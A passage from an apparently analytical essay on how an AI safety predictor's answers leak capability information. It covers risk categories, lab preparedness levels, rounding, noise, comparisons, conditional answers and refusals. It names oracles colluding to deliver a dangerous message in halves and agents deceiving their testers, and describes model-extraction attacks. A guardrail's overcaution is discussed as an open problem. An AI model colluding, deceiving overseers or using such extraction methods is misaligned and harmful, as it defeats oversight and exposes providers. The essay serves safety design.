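Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that safe answers can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. If they ask two oracles for five bits each, the oracles could collude to deliver a dangerous message in two halves. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, which removes the incentive to collude. This would not reduce leakage, because an asker can combine honest answers without collusion.

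### What coarse categories cost

Risk categories can mislead the people who rely on them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued that tables combining ratings of a hazard's frequency and severity can rank hazards in the wrong order.

For example, suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and "high" means above 0.5. A design rated low on both gets low priority, and a design rated high on only one gets medium priority.

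| | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Design B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Design A's expected harm is four times that of the other design, yet it gets the lower priority. In both designs, probability and severity add up to 0.75. In any group of designds with that sum, every low-priority design has a greater expected harm than every medium-priority one, so the matrix does worse than a random ranking.

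The reversal comes from rounding two quantities before combining them. A predictor can avoid it by calculating the expected harm first and then choosing the category. Designs in different categories will then be in the right order, but those in the same category still can't be told apart. In the five-category scheme above, a developer who cuts the probability of danger from 0.39 to 0.31 sees no change in category, while a further cut to 0.29 moves the design from "high" to "medium".

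Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as a way to make priorities more consistent and focus decision-makers on the highest risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing them with numerical estimates and full probability distributions. For a predictor, this would release the information the categories were meant to withhold.

### Published capability levels

AI companies already publish coarse verdicts on their own models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

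Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels for severe risks. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, alongside its existing Critical Capability Levels.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy also linked capability levels to required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026, centres on written risk reports, with provisions for redaction and external review, and covers the safety levels only in an appendix. A redacted report can explain far more than a risk category can, but someone has to judge what each unredacted passage reveals.

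A recent OpenAI announcement shows what a rival can learn from a risk level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

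If there are four possible statuses (below High, High, "Critical not ruled out" and Critical), the announcement carried at most two bits of information on average. Because the definition is public, rivals could learn from the announcement that a competitor might have reached a specific and valuable ability, and when. They could not learn how, and "cannot rule out" could mean anything from a moderate suspicion to near certainty. But the announcement gave rivals who were considering investing in the same abilities a new reason to do so.

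The safeguards that follow a rating can reveal more than the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It attributed the slowdown to both the Astra findings and a separate security incident. Rivals learned something about OpenAI's timetable from this disclosure. If a company ties its safeguards to capability levels, outsiders who notice the safeguards may also be able to infer a level it has not published.

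Some risk levels directly describe a competitive advantage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement, which depends on how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers. A published High rating in that category would give rivals an estimate of how much AI is helping OpenAI's research.

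## Probabilities of limited precision

A developer whose limit is a 0.3 probability of danger needs only a yes/no verdict. Suppose the predictor instead gives an exact probability of 0.41. In the second version of the running example, where c = (p − 0.05) / 0.45, this reveals that the predictor gives the design an 80% chance of working. The developer would also have dropped the design at 0.31 or 0.49, but c would have been 0.58 or 0.98.

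Rounding to the nearest tenth turns 0.41 into 0.4. An answer of 0.4 covers probabilities from 0.35 to 0.45, so c could be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.89. Because p can only run from 0.05 to 0.5 in this example, there are only five possible rounded answers, from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes rounding to tenths equivalent to a scheme with five numbered categories.

### Why a useful forecast has to leak

The logarithmic score measures a forecast's usefulness in bits. It penalises a forecast by log2(1/q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of a 14% chance of danger receives a penalty of 2.84 bits if the design is dangerous and 0.22 bits if it is safe.

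A predictor that gives the base rate of 14% for every design has an average penalty of 0.584 bits, which is the entropy of danger. A calibrated predictor that tells designs apart does better, and the size of its gain follows in three steps:

- Among the designs to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are dangerous. Their average penalty is p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)), which is the entropy of a yes/no fact with probability p.
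- Averaging this over all the forecasts gives the uncertainty about danger that remains once the reader has seen the forecast.
- The gain over the base rate is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. That is the mutual information between the forecast and the danger.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved a more general version for every strictly proper score, meaning one on which forecasters do best only by giving their honest probabilities. The average score equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ from one forecast to another, and for the logarithmic score it is the mutual information.

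Usefulness and leakage are therefore measured in the same units. The table compares three calibrated predictors on the 100 designs from the running example. The weakest can only separate the designs into 40 promising ones, of which 16 are capable, and 60 others, of which 4 are capable.

| What the predictor can identify | Its two answers | Gain about danger (bits) | Leakage about capability (bits) |
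|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 promising designs | 23% and 8% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| The 20 capable designs | 50% and 5% | 0.155 | 0.72 |
| The 14 dangerous designs | 100% and 0% | 0.584 | 0.155 |

All three predictors give one of two answers. The one that identifies capable designs is about five times as useful as the weakest one and leaks about six times as much about capability. In the same format, a better predictor always reveals more about danger, but not always more about capability. The predictor that identifies dangerous designs is the most useful, yet it leaks far less about capability than the one that identifies capable designs, because its answers also reflect what makes some capable agents harmless.

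Distorting the probabilities by a fixed rule doesn't help. If a predictor added 0.1 to every answer, its resolution would stay the same and only the calibration penalty would rise. The distortion would mislead a developer who took the number at face value. But a rival with a record of past answers and outcomes could work out the rule and subtract 0.1.

### What "I do not know" reveals

An answer of "I do not know" can also be informative if the predictor has a good record. Suppose failure is easier to recognise than success. The predictor recognises 72 of the 80 incapable designs as hopeless and 10 of the 20 capable ones as workable, and answers "I do not know" for the remaining 18. Ten of those 18 are capable, so the answer raises the reader's probability that the design works from 20% to 56%. It reveals as much about capability as an answer of 30% danger would.

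An answer of "I do not know" is evidence about whether a design is good only if the predictor is unsure about good and bad designs at different rates. A rival can learn those rates by testing the predictor on known designs. The answer may also suggest that a design is new, since the predictor's data do not show whether it works.

### Rounding, noise and upper bounds

Bröcker's results imply that a rounded forecast can never have more resolution than the original, but the loss can be very small. If exact probabilities are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.45, replacing them all with 0.4 removes about 0.0025 bits of information about danger and 0.018 bits about capability. Rounding therefore does little to hide whether a single design is likely to work. It is better at hiding differences between variants from a rival who compares them, because a change that raises c from 0.70 to 0.85 leaves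 the answer at 0.4.

Alternatively, the predictor could add noise, such as a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. A reader who sees 0.41 then knows only that p is between 0.31 and 0.5, which puts c between 0.58 and 1. But if the predictor draws new noise each time, the reader can repeat the question and average the answers. After 100 repeats, the typical error is about 0.006 in p and 0.013 in c. Repeating the question doesn't help if the predictor rounds instead, because the answer is always the same.

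The usual remedy is to add the same noise each time a question is asked. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, showed how this can fail. They studied the method behind TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that counts census respondents with chosen characteristics. It adds a small random error to each count, and two questions that pick out the same people get the same error. Asghar and Kaafar got round this by using different questions to find the same count. For example, a suburb's population equals the number of people under 30 plus the number aged 30 and over, and also the number under 40 plus the number aged 40 and over. Each split brings new errors, which average out. In a test on synthetic data with errors of up to two either way, 400 questions per value were enough to recover the exact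 counts for a whole column. The attack also recovered small counts that the method replaces with zero.

An asker can invent equivalent questions even more easily if the predictor accepts arbitrary statements, by combining the claim that the design is dangerous with random events of known probability, as in the search for a threshold. Each combination would get new noise. Asghar and Kaafar recommend increasing the noise with the number of questions, which a formal privacy guarantee also requires.

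A predictor could instead report only a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound for use in a guardrail. Its predictor, like Scientist AI, weights many theories of the world by plausibility. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory that passes a plausibility test, rather than an average over all the theories. A theory passes if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

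They proved that if α is less than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, but the true theory must be among those the predictor considers.

The bound hides part of the forecast, although it was not meant to limit leakage. Suppose three theories with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put a design's probability of danger at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The average is 0.23, from which a reader could infer that c is 0.4. If α is 0.2, the two heaviest theories pass the test and the bound is 0.40. Even a reader who knows the weights and α can infer from the bound only that c is between 0.23 and 0.80. That range is more than twice as wide as the one left by rounding to 0.4.

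Low bounds reveal more. A bound of 0.08 means that no theory passing the test gives the design more than a 7% chance of working, so a rival can abandon the design with some confidence. The protection also fades as the predictor learns, because with independent observations the true theory eventually gains almost all the weight and the bound approaches the exact probability.

Caution can also disadvantage honest users. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions and had to learn how rewarding each one was. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate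 settings, it performed much like a guardrail based on the ordinary average. They list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the predictor receives. A developer who received such bounds might abandon safe designs, and could not rank two designs reliably, since one bound may be much looser than the other.

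### How much accuracy rounding costs

The best evidence on how rounding affects accuracy comes from human forecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the probability scale into bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then measured how much this worsened the average Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better).

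| Forecasters | 7 equal bins | 3 equal bins | 2 equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| All forecasters | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

The percentage losses for superforecasters are high partly because their scores were already close to zero and a few questions pull up the averages. Even so, their median loss was 10.2% with seven bins and 141.7% with two. Coarse formats discard the most information when the forecaster is good, as the resolution identity would suggest. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins, so rounding to the nearest tenth would probably have made their forecasts only slightly less accurate. A better predictor would need finer answers to convey all its information.

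The spacing of the bins matters as well as their number. US intelligence guidelines also divide the scale into seven bins, but the bins are narrow at the two ends and wider elsewhere. Under that scheme, superforecasters' scores worsened by 6.1% on average, compared with 40.4% for seven equal bins. Both schemes cap leakage at 2.8 bits. For safety verdicts, narrow bins at the low end would help a developer distinguish a 1% danger from a 5% one. In the running example, they would also reveal little of value to a rival, because the designs with a low probability of danger are those the predictor rates as likely to fail.

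Friedman and colleagues studied political events that were on average 76 days away, so the exact losses may not carry over to agent designs.

### Evidence from attempts to copy models

Research on copying AI models shows how much limited precision hinders someone who collects many answers. Copying also directly threatens a predictor, because a rival who trained a good enough copy on its answers could get exact probabilities from the copy without restriction.

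In early tests, rounding protected models poorly against copying. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied simple classifiers by solving for their parameters from the probabilities they returned. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than copying from category labels alone. Even labels were enough for an attacker who could ask about 100 times as many questions, or 26,000 on average for one type of classifier. For neural networks, *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimal places did not hinder copying, and that rounding to one weakened it but did not prevent it.

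With language models, the question has been whether to release probabilities at all. These models assign a probability to every possible next token, but common interfaces return at most 20 of these probabilities, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such probabilities to recover one layer from each of two OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces.

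Users can sometimes recover the numbers even when an interface withholds them. Carlini and colleagues also considered interfaces that return only text but let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. By finding the adjustments at which the model's choice of token changed, they could recover each hidden score with fewer than four queries on average. Searching for the threshold of a yes/no verdict works on the same principle. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a simpler method of sampling the model's text repeatedly and counting how often each token appears.

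Text can also convey more capability than the probabilities do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the improved model's scores for only the most likely tokens transferred 12% of the gain, and training it on the scores for all tokens transferred 56%. Training it on the improved model's written solutions transferred 96%.

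*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a model's text to hinder copying. Rewording the answers barely affected the copy. Replacing up to 30% of them with wrong ones also had little effect, apart from some loss of conversational quality. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answer cut the copy's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. It did not lower the coding score, probably because a finished program already contains most of what the copy needs to learn. Like Kaneko and Baldwin's results, this suggests that a predictor's explanations help a copier more than the decimal places in its probabilities do.

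*ADS-C* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for defences against copying. For each percentage point of accuracy that honest users lose, the copier should lose more than one. Otherwise, the provider might as well release a worse model. Rounding fails the equivalent test in this section's version of the running example, because a worse predictor that could tell only that c was between 0.67 and 0.89 would give the same answer, 0.4, as a better predictor that rounds. Noise also fails because it only blurs c. To do better, a predictor needs evidence about danger that does not come from capability, and an answer format that conveys only this evidence.

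## Comparative and conditional answers

A predictor can also state only which of the two designs is more dangerous, without giving either one's probability. That answer carries at most one bit. In the second version of the running example, where the probability of danger depends only on c, "A is more dangerous than B" also means that the predictor considers A more likely to work.

This inference requires both designs to have the same danger rates. Suppose B will run in a sealed environment that lowers its danger rate when capable from 0.5 to 0.1. B's probability of danger then cannot exceed 0.1, so A is more dangerous if its chance of being capable is above 11%, even if B is almost certain to be capable.

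### Tournaments and rankings

A rival with sixteen designs can find the most dangerous one with fifteen comparisons by running a knockout tournament. Fewer would not be enough, because each of the other fifteen designs has to lose at least once. Suppose each design independently has a 20% chance of being capable, and the predictor is always right about which ones are. The winner is then capable unless all sixteen designs are incapable, which has a probability of 0.8^16, or about 3%. Fifteen one-bit answers therefore raise the rival's chance of success with a single build from 20% to about 97%.

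A full ranking contains more information. Sixteen designs have 16! possible orders, and log2(16!) is about 44.3 bits, so a rival needs at least 45 comparisons to be sure of the order. By contrast, sixteen probabilities with seven binary digits each could carry up to 112 bits.

An asker who knows what the order depends on needs far fewer comparisons. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space and that items rank by their distance from an unknown ideal point. It gives the example of an eye test, in which a doctor finds the right lenses by asking "better or worse?" a few times. A ranking of 1,000 items contains about 8,529 bits in general, but only about 37 if the items have known positions in two dimensions. The paper's method skips every comparison whose result follows from earlier answers, so the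 average number it needs for n items is roughly proportional to d log n. An asker who chose pairs at random would need almost all of the 499,500 possible comparisons for 1,000 items. For agent designs, though, a rival would need to know in advance which few characteristics matter, which is already capability detail.

A ranking does not show how good the designs are. Sixteen designs with a 1–5% chance of working can have the same order as sixteen with a 50–95% chance. But a rival can estimate those chances by including designs whose chances they already know. *A Survey on Property-Preserving Database Encryption Techniques in the Cloud* (2023) describes the same weakness in databases that encrypt values but preserve their order. An attacker who wants to know someone's salary adds a fictitious employee with a chosen salary, sorts the table by pay to see who earns more, and repeats this until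 only one salary is possible. A rival with fifteen reference designs at evenly spaced values of c could place a new design in one of sixteen ranges with four comparisons.

A careful developer can also use a reference design, by comparing a new design with a system already in use whose risk the developer accepts. If the answer is "less dangerous than that system", the developer has enough information to act. A comparison between two new designs doesn't show whether to go ahead, since both may be too dangerous.

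Making the predictor sometimes name the wrong design, more often when the two are close, is meant to blur comparisons but can reveal more than exact answers would. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) points out that exact comparisons stay the same if every underlying value doubles, so they cannot show the size of a difference. If the error rate depends smoothly on the difference, an asker can learn about its size from how often each design is named. Suppose the predictor names A with probability 0.5 plus the difference in danger, and the asker knows this rule and can draw fresh answers about the same pair. If A is named 70% of the time, the asker will infer a difference of 0.2 in danger and 0.44 in c.

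### Searching with comparisons alone

Comparisons can also guide a search for designs that nobody has written down yet. People usually tune a system by trying some settings, measuring the result and adjusting. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) asked how much worse a searcher does without measurements, learning only which of two settings is better.

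In the model, one searcher receives the value of each setting plus a random error with variance σ², while another receives only comparisons between settings. Each comparison is correct with probability of at least 1/2 + min(δ, μ × gap^(κ−1)), where the gap is the true difference between the two values and δ, μ and κ are constants that describe how reliable the comparisons are. Reliability does not depend on the gap when κ is 1, but when κ is 2, the probability of a correct comparison approaches 1/2 as the gap shrinks, as happens when someone compares two measurements with normally distributed errors.

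Jamieson and colleagues proved that with n settings to tune and T noisy measurements, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(nσ²/T). Their own method, which uses only comparisons with κ = 2, achieves an error of the order of √(n³σ²/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as T grows, so halving either one takes four times as many queries. The bound for comparisons grows faster with the number of settings. With ten settings, the comparison method may need up to 100 times as many queries as the minimum for measurements, ignoring constants.

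Comparisons work so well because differences near the best setting are small relative to the noise, so most of the digits in a measurement are noise. When the difference is small and the errors are normally distributed, knowing only which measurement was higher preserves about 64% of the information in the measured difference.

One-bit answers can be nearly as good even when the predictor's answers contain no random error, a case this explanation doesn't cover. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) proves that for smooth functions with a single valley, a searcher with exact comparisons needs the same number of queries, up to logarithmic factors, as one with exact values. This holds over a wide range of target accuracies.

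The 2012 result assumes that the function is strongly convex, meaning that it has one lowest point and curves upwards from it at no less than some minimum rate. It also assumes that the function's slope does not change abruptly, that the searcher can adjust every setting continuously, and that errors in different comparisons are independent.

Agent designs meet these conditions poorly. Some settings, such as how long an agent may run, are continuous, but much of a design is code and written instructions, where small edits can change quality abruptly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped searches in which language models wrote and revised algorithms for six tasks, and found many separate local optima of similar quality, especially in combinatorial problems. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured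 how quickly the performance of two prompts diverges as their meanings grow further apart. Performance diverged over short distances in two of three tasks, including one with agents operating everyday apps, but stayed similar over about four times the distance in the third. It is also doubtful that errors are independent, since a predictor that misjudges a design will probably make the same mistake each time.

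Later theory no longer assumes that the function has a single valley, but its guarantees are weaker. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) analyses a method for smooth functions of any shape. The method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the function is nearly flat, which may be far from the best point.

Comparisons have nevertheless worked on text and code without any such guarantee. In *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote several candidate answers to a problem and repeatedly chose the better of two. A program turned these choices into a rating for each candidate, and the model wrote new candidates based on the highest-rated ones. The model was never given a score or a correct answer. The method reached 94% on a set of mathematics questions, 20 percentage points above the best alternative, and 37% on a programming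 test, over 12 points above similar methods.

A rival may not need to understand why one design beats another. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code after seeing a task they failed. In 145 such rewrites, the new agent solved the failed task 12 times, while about 16 successes would be expected if the agents had ignored which task they saw. The paper also simulates the process with edits that made no difference on average. Keeping the versions that happened to score well was enough to raise the best simulated score to 0.51, close to the 0.50 in the real run. Without this selection, the best score was only 0.24. Comparisons of danger would be a less direct guide to capability than the benchmark scores the Darwin Gödel Machine used, but these results suggest that reliable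 selection can make up for undirected changes.

A predictor's comparison could also be more useful to a rival than a test. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes an agent that won all six judgments against a reference agent in one run, then lost all six in the next with the same workflow, after getting stuck repeating a command. A rival who tests designs must average over many runs, whereas a good predictor would already have allowed for this variation.

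### Answers that begin with "if"

A conditional answer tries to leave out the predictor's opinion of whether the design works. In the running example, "If this design works as intended, the chance of danger is 0.5" is true whatever the value of c, so it reveals nothing about c. The asker supplies their own estimate of the chance that the design works. A developer who puts that chance at 60%, and knows the danger rate for failed designs, can calculate an overall danger of 0.32. A developer whose tests show that the design works can use the 0.5 directly and loses no information. Someone with no evidence about the design has to use the general success rate of 20%, which gives an overall danger of 0.14.

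The answer is useful only if the asker does not already know the danger rate. In the running example, every capable design has the same rate, so a developer who knows it learns nothing new, but real designs will differ. An agent that needs human approval for every action might have a danger rate of 0.1, and the developer could learn this without learning whether the agent is likely to work.

Bengio and colleagues' Predictor can already answer in this form, but it also lets an asker choose conditions that bring the capability detail back.

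The simplest way to find c is to ask for the unconditional probability as well. If the predictor puts the probability of danger at 0.5 when the design works, 0.05 when it does not, and 0.32 overall, c must be 0.6. The asker does not need to know the danger rates beforehand, because the predictor has supplied them. Even without the 0.05, an asker who is sure that this rate is between 0 and 0.1 can place c between 0.55 and 0.64.

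Refusing unconditional questions would not prevent this. An asker can add a condition that is certainly true, such as "if 7 is a prime number". They can also reverse the question and ask how likely the design is to work if it turns out to be dangerous. For a design with c = 0.2, the answer is 71%, the same as after a "dangerous" verdict in the first version of the example. The asker can then divide the odds by ten to recover c. To protect c, the predictor would have to accept only a fixed set of conditions and withhold every other answer that depends on c, including risk categories and comparisons.

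Comparing conditional answers can also show which design features matter. An agent that "works" may be moderately or highly capable, and more capable agents may be more dangerous. Suppose moderately capable agents are dangerous 30% of the time and highly capable ones 70%. If adding a memory component raises the conditional answer from 34% to 62%, an asker who knows these rates can infer that the chance of a working agent being highly capable has risen from 10% to 80%.

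*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a large set of such contrasts can reveal. It analyses 28,568 ways of organising several language models to solve puzzles, and compares the scores of workflows with and without a given feature. Workflows in which the models took turns adding to a shared document scored 0.135 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which they debated. Starting with separate attempts and combining them once lowered the score by 0.045. Running the whole collection cost about $4,454. The paper used test scores, but a rival could analyse conditional safety verdicts in the same way, and could choose pairs of designs that differ in only one feature.

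One remedy is to specify the agent's ability in the condition, for example "if this agent scores 60% on a named test". Differences between answers then reflect what makes agents of equal measured ability more or less dangerous. But the developer must know the agent's score to use the answer, and may have to build the agent to find out.

A conditional answer can also contain advice, since "safe if step 3 is replaced by X" gives the asker part of a design. Choosing X from 1,000 components conveys up to 10 bits, and letting the predictor word the condition freely could convey far more. The danger is smaller if the asker proposes X, because the predictor then adds only a probability, but the asker could still test components one at a time.

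A designer could instead restrict the predictor to a preset list of safeguards, such as removing internet access or requiring human approval. With eight safeguards, the predictor could name any of 256 combinations, which would convey at most 8 bits and would not describe a component. The choice can still hint at what the agent can do. "Safe provided that it cannot copy itself to other computers" suggests that the predictor thinks the agent might be able to. The predictor could avoid choosing by always giving the probability of danger with all eight safeguards in place, but a developer who needed only one of them would not find out which.

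### Conditional assurances

Engineers have long worked with statements of the form "safe provided that these properties hold". They often argue that a system is safe in a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on other claims or on evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of drawing such arguments, also lets them include an assumption, defined as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" that must be valid for the claim to be valid. For example, an argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard may assume that they have identified all the credible ones.

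An assumption in a safety case often marks where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes arguing that one system is safe given that another is in a certain configuration. Adelard, which makes safety-case software, notes that an assumption can show that another party is dealing with a claim. A predictor's conditional assurance likewise leaves the developer to establish the condition. But a safety case also sets out the argument from the assumptions to the conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge it and look for missing assumptions. A predictor that hides its reasoning to protect capability detail gives the developer only the list of conditions.

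The developer may need to be very sure that the conditions hold. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of danger at 2% if ten conditions all hold, and gives no figure for what happens otherwise. A developer who is 90% sure that they all hold can only conclude that the danger is below about 12%, because the agent could be certain to cause harm if any condition fails. To lower this limit to 5%, the developer must be about 97% sure that all ten hold. If the conditions are independent and equally likely to hold, that means being 99.7% sure of each. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express the confidence a safety case deserves, and that reviewers should also consider negative evidence and residual doubts.

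Some conditions are much easier to check than others. A developer can decide before building an agent that it will have no internet access, enforce this with separate hardware and monitor it during use. "Provided that the agent works as intended" is harder to check, because the developer may have to build the agent to find out. "Provided that it does not deceive its testers" may be as hard to establish as safety itself, since an agent that deceives its testers could also pass their tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which found significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed, uses such deception as a case study. At the extreme, the verdict "safe provided that it is not dangerous" reveals nothing about any design, but the developer must still do all the work of assessing the agent's safety.

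The developer also has to know whether a condition describes something observed or something imposed. Suppose most agents denied internet access have been weak. Perhaps only 6% of agents without access have been dangerous, but a highly capable agent might still have a 20% chance of being dangerous after its access is cut off. The developer needs the second figure. Bengio and colleagues' framework can represent both observations and interventions, but the question must make clear which one the developer means.

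Every assurance also depends on the predictor being right. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the available data are enough for a predictor to recognise the relevant hazards. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, or *AI Safety* (2026) for short, therefore recommends combining Scientist AI's predictions with independent verification and operational controls. A developer who receives a conditional assurance would need independent verification to check the conditions before the agent runs, and operational controls to stop the agent if a condition later fails.

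## What a refusal reveals

A predictor can also refuse to answer. A refusal reveals information too, and how much depends on the rule that determines which questions the predictor refuses.

Suppose the predictor in the running example has the facts about both danger and capability, and its designers try to hide which designs are capable by making it refuse exactly when a design is capable. An asker who knows the rule learns from a refusal that the design is capable, and from any verdict that it is not. This removes all 0.72 bits of the asker's uncertainty about capability, over four times the 0.155 bits that a yes/no verdict on every design would remove. A rival could build only the refused designs and be sure of getting a capable agent. The rule also denies verdicts to careful developers with capable designs, who need them most. Keeping the rule secret would not help for long, because an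 asker could work it out by testing the predictor on designs whose capability they already know.

A predictor that says "safe" when that is true and refuses otherwise reveals as much as one that gives both verdicts. The designers might try this because "safe" lowers the asker's belief that a design is capable, while "dangerous" raises it. But the predictor would refuse exactly the 14 dangerous designs, so a refusal would mean "dangerous". The "noprediction" reply in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail could have the same weakness. If its designers counted help with building a dangerous agent as a harm, "noprediction" would appear mostly for designs that are likely to work.

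A predictor that refuses based only on a question's wording reveals nothing about the design. If it refuses every question that contains the word "memory", the asker can predict the refusal before submitting the question. The list of forbidden words may hint at which ideas are promising, but the hint is the same whatever the asker submits. The asker can also evade the rule easily by describing the same component in other words.

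### Refusals in database auditing

Computer scientists met this problem in databases that answer questions about groups of people while protecting facts about individuals. Cynthia Dwork's review *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* (2011) gives the example of a medical database known to include a Mr X. One question asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and another asks how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr X has the trait. A query auditor is a program meant to prevent this by checking each new question against the earlier questions and answers, and refusing if another answer would expose a protected value.

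*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; journal version of a 2005 conference paper) showed that the auditor's refusals can expose the values it protects. In the standard illustration, an asker requests the sum of three secret numbers, and the auditor answers 15. The asker then requests the largest, and the auditor refuses.

The asker can work out why the auditor refused. The largest number can't be below 5, because the three would then add up to less than 15. If it were above 5, say 8, the answer would not show which of the three was 8, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. So the largest number must be exactly 5, which means all three are 5, and the refusal has revealed every number in the database, just as the answer would have.

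In other cases, a refusal reveals only part of a secret and a later answer supplies the rest. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three numbers between 0 and 100. The auditor must not let the asker narrow any of them down to a range one unit wide. The asker requests the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. It would refuse only if the sum were at most 1 or at least 199, so the asker learns that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The asker then requests the sum of the second and third numbers. The auditor answers 50, which looks harmless by itself but rules out a second number of 99 or more. The first two numbers must therefore be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

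This auditor ignored what its first refusal had revealed when it made its second decision. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and uses it in every later decision. The method covers sums, maximums and similar calculations, where a refusal translates into mathematical constraints on the data. A predictor would have to do the same for free-form questions about agent designs, and nobody has a comparable method for those.

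### Refusals the asker can predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues propose simulatable auditing as a remedy. An auditor is simulatable if another program, the simulator, could make the same decisions without access to the database, using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The asker has this information too, and so could run the simulator and predict every refusal.

The asker learns nothing about the data from a refusal they could have predicted. The auditor makes the same decision for every database that fits the earlier answers, so a refusal doesn't change how likely each one is to be the real one.

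In the example with the sum of 15, a simulatable auditor has to refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers are. If they are 1, 4 and 10, answering "10" would not reveal which number was which. But if the auditor answered whenever the answer was safe, it would refuse only when all three numbers were 5, so a refusal would reveal them. Simulatability therefore makes the auditor refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

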